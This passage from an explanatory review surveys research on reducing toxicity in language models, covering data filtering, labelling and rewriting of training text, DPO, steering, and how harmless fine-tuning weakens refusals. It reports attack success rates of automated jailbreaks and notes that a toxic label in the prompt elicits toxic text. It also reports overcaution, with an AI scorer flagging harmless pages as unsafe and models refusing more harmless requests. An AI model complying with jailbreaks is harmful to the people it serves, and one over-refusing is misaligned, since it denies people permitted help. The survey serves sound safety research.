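Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment on these choices, described in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing one thing about the training text each time. To test toxicity filtering, they used Perspective to score the documents in a version of C4 without its word-list filter. For each of five thresholds, they removed the documents that scored above it and trained a new model on the rest. They also tried C4's original word list and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

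The researchers measured toxic generation with RealToxicityPrompts and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. To see whether the models could recognise toxic text, they fine-tuned the models on labelled examples and tested them on new ones. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on dozens of question sets. The table gives the percentage changes from the model trained on the unfiltered text.

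| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Toxic generation | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Remove scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Remove scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
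| Word list | 78.6% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |
| Remove scores below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter roughly halved toxic generation, but it removed 39% of C4 and lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. Filtering also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text, mostly on the hardest material. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a set of adversarial examples of hate speech, but by less than two points on two easier tests.

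Longpre and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may have done worse at question answering simply because they had less text to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 8% of C4 improved both question answering and recognition. Some of the documents that Perspective scores as toxic apparently contain useful material. On average, they are 2.5 times as long as other C4 documents and score higher for writing quality.

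The classifier reduced toxic generation almost as much as the word list did, while removing less of the data (14% rather than 21%). This comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because Perspective was used both to select the documents to remove and to score the models' output.

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It improved question answering by 0.7% to 2.5% on average, but raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%. One possible reason is that books contain a lot of swearing and sex, so a filter that favours text that resembles books may keep more of both.

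However, the increase in toxic generation is uncertain. Most of it came from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the unfiltered model scored 3.4, give or take 0.6. The unfiltered C4 baseline in the toxicity experiments scored 3.9 on the same test, and using that figure would remove much of the increase. An inverse quality filter, which removed the best pages, also raised toxic generation by about the same amount. The result therefore doesn't prove that quality filters add toxicity, but it is a reason not to rely on them to remove it.

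In a third set of experiments, Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets. Books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts each made up about 7% of the Pile. Removing the books lowered toxic generation by 6.2%, and removing the Reddit-linked pages lowered it by 5.2%. Removing Wikipedia, which made up 2% of the data, raised toxic generation by 4.2%, presumably because the remaining text was slightly more toxic on average.

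Dropping a whole source removes useful text along with toxic text. Removing books, for example, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the documents in the Pile that scored above 0.9 for toxicity, toxic generation fell by 9.2% and they lost only 2.6% of the data.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of removing forum posts. Leaving out the "social" part of the Pile made almost no difference to toxic generation, but that part was only about 1% of the data. It consisted of chat logs, film subtitles, emails, parliamentary proceedings and Hacker News, with no posts from Reddit or 4chan. Longpre and colleagues also trained each model only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

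### Adding 4chan instead of removing it

Longpre and colleagues concluded that during pretraining, developers should worry less about toxic output, which later methods can reduce, and more about whether the model can recognise toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger idea that a model that has seen more toxic text is easier to detoxify afterwards.

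They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two models trained at each level. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including an instruction to be respectful, fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on better and worse answers, and steering. Perspective scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The next table gives the scores on ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 demographic groups, and the models' loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse prediction.

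| Method | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

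Adding 4chan data made the base model more toxic, as Longpre's results would predict. After preference training, however, the 4chan model was less toxic, scoring 27.5 against 38.9 for the model trained on C4 alone. The gap was larger on RealToxicityPrompts, where the scores were 13.0 and 29.7. After fine-tuning on example answers, the two models differed by less than two points, so the benefit depends heavily on the kind of post-training.

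Weak steering gave the most impressive result, cutting toxicity by two thirds with hardly any increase in loss. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model but damaged its predictions more than the C4 model's.

Li and colleagues explain these results by how separately a model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than its internal space has dimensions, so the directions that correspond to them overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and define it for concept i as:

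Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of concept i. The entanglement is 0 if that direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the directions for toxicity and human anatomy overlap by 0.8. Pushing the model's internal state one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the anatomy direction, which could worsen its answers to medical questions. If the toxicity direction overlaps little with the others, steering can suppress toxicity with less damage.

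One experiment tested whether more data reduces entanglement by training a tiny model with four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns. The average entanglement can't be lower than √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43, however the patterns are arranged. Patterns that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, but it fell towards the level of the others, about 0.8, as the rare patterns became more common.

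The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of individual parts of the model. The probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan text. But more of them were highly accurate, which helps steering because steering targets the parts with the most accurate probes. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show that lower entanglement caused the improvement after preference training.

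With strong steering, the 4chan model also seemed to resist attacks slightly better than the C4 model. Li and colleagues used an automated method to find text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the C4 model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance. Without steering, they succeeded on at least 80% of the requests for both models.

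### How far the results apply

The two studies are compatible. Both found that a model trained on more toxic text produces more of it and recognises it better, but Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any detoxification, while Li and colleagues also measured it afterwards. A developer that releases a base model therefore has a good reason to filter. Aggressive filtering could be counterproductive for an assistant, and Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest text made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

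But Li's result is too narrow to justify adding forum abuse to a large model's training data. It comes from one small model, one forum and one scorer. Li and colleagues used 20 to 26 billion tokens, while Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. Li and colleagues also chose 10% 4chan text as the best level after seeing the results on ToxiGen, which probably makes the advantage look somewhat larger than it is. With 20% 4chan text, the score after preference training rose again to 29.3.

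The experiment also doesn't test the choice most developers face. Li and colleagues treated C4 as almost free of toxic text, but Mendu and colleagues classified 2.1% of its pages as toxic, so the experiment compared a little toxic text with a lot of it. To decide whether to remove the most toxic 1% of web pages, a developer would need to compare a model trained without those pages to an unfiltered model, after giving both the same post-training.

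As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment on a much larger model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has a similar design but studies misaligned behaviour rather than toxicity. It compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, both with added examples of well-behaved AI. Filtering gave the base models a small advantage, which largely disappeared after post-training. If toxicity works the same way, filtering would neither help nor harm a post-trained assistant much.

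### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents discards a long, useful article because of one abusive paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a more precise method that removes individual tokens. They targeted medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

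Their classifier labels every token as medical or not, using the text on both sides of it. In one version of the method, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Masking adds a switch, mₜ, to the prediction error that training minimises:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

The switch is 0 for a medical token and 1 for every other token. In a second version, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the original token never reaches the model.

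Token filtering did less damage to related knowledge, such as biology, than document filtering that suppressed medicine equally well. It also became more effective as models grew. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the largest models trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match those trained with document filtering.

Rathi and Radford then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. So in this experiment, removing a subject didn't necessarily make the model harder to control, although Li's results might suggest it would.

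Rathi and Radford explain why toxicity may differ from medical knowledge. A model trained without medical tokens can learn to refuse whenever a prompt contains unfamiliar words. Toxic text is mostly familiar words in a hostile context, so a model has to understand the context to recognise it. Consistent with this, their filtered models could separate medicine from other subjects but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Nobody appears to have tested token filtering on insults or hate speech at a comparable scale.

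Developers may not keep filtering as heavily as they do now. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl. Small models did best on filtered text, but large models that trained for long enough did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. They estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, not filtering could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual formula, that is about 700 times the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model once on the whole pool.

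None of their filters targeted toxicity, and they measured how well the models predicted text and scored on standard benchmarks, but not toxic output. A model trained this way could be more capable and also more toxic, so post-training would have to do more to reduce toxicity.

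## Can toxic text be rewritten or labelled instead of removed?

Developers can label or rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it, or penalise the model for learning it. In small models, each method has beaten deletion in at least one test. Labelling requires the fewest resources, but most of its benefit disappears unless the prompt also includes a label. Rewriting requires more and sometimes changes what a text means. Penalising toxic tokens during pretraining makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

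*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of rewriting a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original caption describes the victims' bodies without comment, and the page then invites visitors to join the conversation. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of American history, often connected to racism.

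### Labelling toxic text

A base model imitates its prompt, so a label at the start can influence everything that follows. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes an early version of this idea, in which a "good" or "bad" marker precedes sentences or lines of the training text, depending on their scores.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA used plain-English labels in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They cut their training text into pieces of 2,000 tokens and scored each piece for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or more, and the researchers gave nine in ten of these a label such as "This is a toxic post". They gave the opposite label to nine in ten of the pieces that scored below 0.1. About 65% of all pieces stayed unlabelled, so the models also trained on plenty of ordinary text.

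The researchers then put the non-toxic label before every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity probability fell by 61% on average across four models, compared with only 17% in models trained on filtered text, in which harmless passages had replaced the toxic ones. In a larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, labelling reduced toxicity probability by 69.5% and filtering by 19.6%. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

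Most of the gain came from the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction was about 54 percentage points smaller, which would make labelling less effective than filtering. Prabhumoye and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who starts a prompt with the toxic label will get toxic text. A company can control how each prompt begins if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it lets people download the model.

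A page's web address can also serve as a label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on pages labelled with their addresses. When a prompt began with English Wikipedia's address, the output scored lower on Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. The address also lowered the score for a model trained without such labels, but by less. This approach needs no toxicity scores for the training text, since every crawled page already comes with an address.

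### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

Maini and colleagues combined labels with rewriting, in six steps:

1. Two classifiers gave each text a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counted.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3, explaining why the subject was sensitive. It used twelve formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced about 100 billion tokens.
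3. A language model turned texts that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues. In each one, a speaker makes a harmful request and another politely refuses and explains why.
4. Llama then turned these dialogues into moral education texts, written like articles on an educational website.
5. Software inserted a warning tag at random places in the harmful texts, in 5% of the token positions. Safe texts never contained the tag.
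6. When the finished model writes, a procedure called Safe Beam Search keeps several possible continuations at once. After each new token, it checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each continuation. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most likely of the rest.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all similar post-training, including examples of refusals, after which every model refused almost all harmful requests. They then trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training can weaken refusals. The table shows the attack success rate after this further training, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. From the third row on, each row adds something to the one above.

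| Training text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| Adding refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |
| Adding warning tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst, and Maini and colleagues suggest that models don't learn how to respond to harmful text if they have never seen it. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training on some 4chan text made a model easier to detoxify.

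The paper also credits moral education with the largest gain, but in its own figures moral education lowered the rate by only 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten texts. The tags had to be there from pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, the attack success rate was about 30%.

These percentages measure compliance with harmful requests, not toxic language, and the refusal dialogues are practice in declining requests of that kind.

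The additions did little harm to the model's general abilities. The average score on nine benchmarks was 42.8% with raw text and 42.9% with rewriting, refusals and moral education.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, repeated the method but introduced the additions at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. The models trained only on safe text before the additions began. With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the additions after 20% or 60% were the safest, and those trained only on safe text were again the least safe. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning worked best. Sam and colleagues think this gives the model longer to learn what the tag means. Models trained this way refused slightly more harmless requests under Safe Beam Search.

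### Replacing toxic words

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, made smaller changes to the text and measured toxic language directly. They told a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rewrite toxic texts in acceptable language. A smaller Qwen model, which they had trained on hate speech, ran alongside it. Words that the hateful model strongly prefers are probably toxic, so the software can find them by comparing the two models' predictions at each token. It first calculates how strongly to intervene:

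α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

Here δ measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. If the models agree, α is 0, and it approaches 1 as they diverge. The software then selects the tokens that the hateful model favours most in comparison with the rewriting model, taking more of them when α is large, and lowers their scores:

s′ᵢ = sᵢ − α|tᵢ|

In this formula, sᵢ is the rewriting model's score for token i and tᵢ is the hateful model's score for it. All other tokens keep their original scores, so the rewriting model can replace a slur without losing the rest of the sentence. The software produces 18 versions of each text and keeps the one that best balances a low Detoxify score with a meaning similar to the original.

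The researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on the rewritten texts and had it continue statements from ToxiGen. Fine-tuning lowered the toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.18. Their abstract reports a fall from 0.42, which is the score of the best competing methods. For statements about disability, a subject the researchers treated as new to the method, the probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

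Most of the improvement came from suppressing the hateful model's words. In a simpler test with one version of each text, the instruction to rewrite lowered toxicity probability only to 0.48, and adding the suppression lowered it to 0.26. Fine-tuning on the rewritten texts also made GPT2-XL more repetitive. The number of different word pairs, relative to output length, fell by about half.

Shao and colleagues present their method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they fine-tuned existing models on 640 rewritten texts, each no longer than 256 tokens, rather than pretraining a model on rewritten data. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a developer rewrote the toxic pages in a full training dataset.

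### Penalising the tokens behind toxic output

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, left the text unchanged and altered what the model learns from it. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of training text counted slightly more. In simplified notation, the score of training token j is:

Sⱼ ≈ (g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ gⱼ

Each g is a gradient, a list of how much a prediction error changes when each of the model's internal numbers changes. The gradient gⱼ is for token j, while g_toxic and g_safe are averages over known toxic and harmless continuations. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the training error is to different changes to those numbers. A token gets a high score if learning to predict it would also make the model better at predicting toxic continuations, but not harmless ones.

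Without the g_safe correction, common words and punctuation can get high scores because they also occur in toxic text. Coalson and colleagues first tried the standard approach, which scores whole documents and lacks this correction. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%.

In the improved method, they selected tokens with scores in the top 1%, and one neighbour on each side, up to 2% of the training text. They then penalised the model for predicting these tokens. In the loss-masking formula, this meant setting the switch mₜ to −1, where Rathi and Radford had set it to 0. In a model with 410 million parameters, ignoring the selected tokens gave a toxicity probability of 0.26, and penalising them gave 0.09. With a stronger penalty, training broke down and the models repeated the same tokens endlessly.

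The next table gives the results for Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The implicit toxicity scores come from a classifier trained to recognise subtler abuse, such as stereotypes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Implicit toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.563 | 18.7 |
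| Word list | 0.448 | 0.455 | 18.5 |
| Toxicity filter | 0.357 | 0.410 | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.230 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity probability by 89%, and the toxicity filter reduced it by 40%. The test somewhat favours IF-Guide, because the toxic continuations used for scoring and the test prompts both came from RealToxicityPrompts, though from different examples. But IF-Guide also did better on AttaQ, a separate set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, where toxicity probability was 0.076 with IF-Guide and 0.251 with the filter.

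The 19% rise in perplexity is a serious drawback for a developer. Coalson and colleagues expect a smaller rise with more training data, since their models learned from only a billion tokens, repeated four times. When they applied the penalty while fine-tuning existing models, toxicity probability still fell by a factor of about four to eight, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. The penalty may therefore be more useful after pretraining than during it.

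### Cost, scale and lost meaning

Labelling text for toxicity requires a developer to score the whole collection, as a classifier-based filter does, but takes little computation after that. Rewriting takes much more. By the usual rules of thumb, generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter of the computation needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The fraction would be far smaller for a large model trained on the same texts. The method of Shao and colleagues takes more computation per text because it runs two models and writes 18 versions.

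IF-Guide also takes a lot of computing time at scale. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work. Using a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours, with similar results. At that rate, scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would still take more than 110,000 processor hours. Coalson and colleagues say the method isn't yet practical for commercial models, although a developer could reuse the selected tokens to train several models.

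All these results come from models that are small by current standards. The largest that any study pretrained, NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model, is about a sixtieth the size of Reflection AI's Beam. The tests of toxic language also used base models or lightly fine-tuned ones. *Safety Pretraining* tested assistants for compliance rather than toxic language, so it remains unclear whether rewritten or labelled training text makes an assistant less abusive.

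Rewriting can also change a text's meaning or leave its prejudice in place. In one example from Shao and colleagues, an angry complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which means nearly the opposite. In another, the rewriting model replaced a slur for Jews but kept the claim that they are in control. A model trained on such text may learn to express the same prejudice politely, which toxicity classifiers are worse at detecting.

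Even careful rewriting can introduce errors. In the Duluth example, the child describes people hanging from trees. The original page mentions no trees, and the mob in fact used a lamp post.

The evidence on factual knowledge is mixed. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, adding rewritten texts to the safest text lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 34.6% to 33.0%. In those by Sam and colleagues, the score was higher when the full set of additions was present from the start (12.7%) than with safe text alone (6.0%).

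The result also depends on the rewriting model's judgement. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B as a safety scorer, it often rated harmless pages as unsafe. It gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and possible radiation exposure, because a joke in the article described the sun as a glowing ball sending out radiation. The researchers chose a different model for scoring but still used Llama to write the new texts, including the moral lessons.

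## How do fine-tuning and steering reduce toxicity, and does it last?

Fine-tuning can remove much of a base model's toxic output, but it seems to suppress the behaviour rather than erase it. In most of the small open models tested, further training on harmless examples brought much of the toxicity back. Steering changes a model's predictions or internal activity while it generates text. It doesn't require retraining, but it often makes the text less fluent or slower to produce.

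### Supervised fine-tuning, human feedback and DPO

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. This makes civil answers more likely, but the examples don't include any answers to avoid.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons between better and worse answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

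1. The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If answer 1 scores two points higher, for example, people should choose it 88% of the time.
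3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the model to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability before step 3. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the answers it was trained on.

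Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the reward model. The model that maximises the quantity in step 3 satisfies this equation:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x)

The last term, c(x), depends only on the prompt. People's choices depend on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels out. The developer can then replace the rewards with the model's own probabilities and train it directly on the pairs of answers. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its loss for one pair is:

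L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

- y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. To reduce toxicity, the developer uses a civil answer as y₊ and a toxic one as y₋.
- The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began. The second does the same for the rejected answer.
- β sets how much a given change in these probabilities affects the loss.
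- σ and the outer logarithm turn the gap between the two terms into a loss, which is small when the preferred answer has gained a lot on the rejected one.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the gap is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and the civil answer becomes twice as likely while the toxic one becomes half as likely, the gap grows to 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, if the toxic one's probability drops by a larger factor.

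Each training step makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, giving the most weight to pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could ruin a model's output.

Developers usually combine several of these methods, so it is hard to credit the improvement in a released assistant to any one of them. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compares the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The base models mirrored toxic prompts, sometimes with a toxicity probability above 98%. The assistant versions' toxicity rates were much lower, but not zero.

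### What DPO changes inside a model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium that produce toxic words and examined how DPO affected them. Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, called its value vector, to the model's internal state, making some words more likely and others less likely.

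The researchers first trained a probe that detected toxic text from the model's internal state with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's toxic direction. Several of these neurons promoted swear words, and one promoted words such as "idiots" and "stupid".

For DPO, the researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was output they had pushed towards toxicity. Training needed only about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text, the average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. After the word "Holy", for example, the model's most likely next word changed from a swear word to "cow".

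The toxic value vectors had barely changed, and every set of weights in the model pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means identical). But the toxic neurons were less active because tiny changes in many earlier neurons had added up to an offset, which moved the model's internal state away from the region where the toxic neurons switch on. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. When they reactivated a few of the toxic neurons, the average toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

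*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee co-wrote, disputes part of this account. The researchers took the original GPT-2 Medium and three newer base models, set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their activity levels after DPO, and changed nothing else. If DPO works mainly by quietening these neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

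Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them pushed less towards toxicity and the rest pushed more, for a net reduction. Neurons that push away from toxicity, which Lee's first study had not considered, also became more active. Yang and colleagues then set all the neurons that contributed to the reduction to the activity levels they had after DPO. This reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

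The two studies disagree about how DPO reduces toxicity, but Yang and colleagues also found that the value vectors hardly changed. The ability to write toxic text therefore seems to survive in all four models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also supports the idea that toxicity is spread widely. The paper reports that an adapted version of a method for removing dangerous knowledge worked poorly on toxicity, and attributes this to toxicity being distributed across layers.

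*MetaSteer* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect DPO to offset a model's internal state, as activation steering does. For any two given tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities changes fastest along one fixed direction in that state, so DPO can act approximately like adding a multiple of that direction. The approximation holds only locally, so it may not describe the whole effect of training on long answers.

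### Does harmless fine-tuning undo the effect?

A bank that builds a chatbot may fine-tune an existing assistant on its own customer service examples. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested this kind of training on six small assistants, using a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that wasn't meant to contain anything toxic. The table shows the share of 2,400 prompts that led to toxic output.

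| Model | Base model | Developer's assistant | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models. In Gemma 2 2B it returned almost to the base model's level, and in Gemma 2B it rose above that level. It did not rise in Llama 2, but Llama 2's assistant version was the most toxic to begin with.

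These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because Hawkins and colleagues chose 1,000 of the prompts for their severe toxicity. On 1,000 random prompts, the rates for Gemma 2 2B followed the same pattern but were lower, at 1.5%, 0.2% and 1.4%. The classifier counted only abuse aimed at groups, so the study provides little evidence about swearing or personal insults.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar effect in GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. After training on the same kind of harmless data, the model produced a death threat and a sexual insult, which the original model had not done in these tests. The fine-tuned model still refused many requests, so a developer who counted only refusals could have missed the change.

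Most other studies measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. In the largest, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight assistants with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data. The attack success rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. The highest rate was 91.7%, in a version of a Mistral model that had started at 24.3%. Training on general instructions or programming tasks usually weakened refusals, while training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not.

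Cao and colleagues tested whether the models had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, they trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests using each assistant's internal activity, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions.

The difference appeared a few tokens later, just before the model starts its answer, where the internal states for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones. In models whose refusals had weakened, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this point. Attack success rates had risen more in models where the separation had shrunk more, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, but the result makes it unlikely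 that these models had lost the information about which requests are harmful.

*DataShield* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a smaller experiment and attributes the damage to a stronger tendency to comply. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) instead treats the damage as forgetting and adapts methods designed to help models retain old skills. Those methods may still help, but if Cao and colleagues are right, the methods need to preserve the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

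*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier research for why this link is fragile: safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, it depends on a small share of the weights, and further training pulls a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, which used far more data. The first explanation fits Cao's results well, since the change appeared just before the first token of the answer.

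Further training on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe. *Alignment Pretraining* describes models that were trained further on multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and their rates of misaligned answers stayed about where they were after post-training. Programming tasks usually weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so the kind of data doesn't fully explain this result. The two findings don't directly conflict, though, because Cao and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests rather than misaligned answers. Mathematics problems usually did little harm in their experiments, but they sharply weakened refusals in one of the eight models, and Maini and colleagues used such problems to weaken refusals in their tests of safer pretraining data.

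### Attempts to make the effect last

If DPO leaves a model able to write toxic text, removing that ability might reduce toxicity for longer. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train a language model and a small network against each other. The small network is trained to detect whether a continuation is toxic from the language model's internal state at each token. The language model is trained to make this detection impossible while keeping its predictions for civil text close to the original ones.

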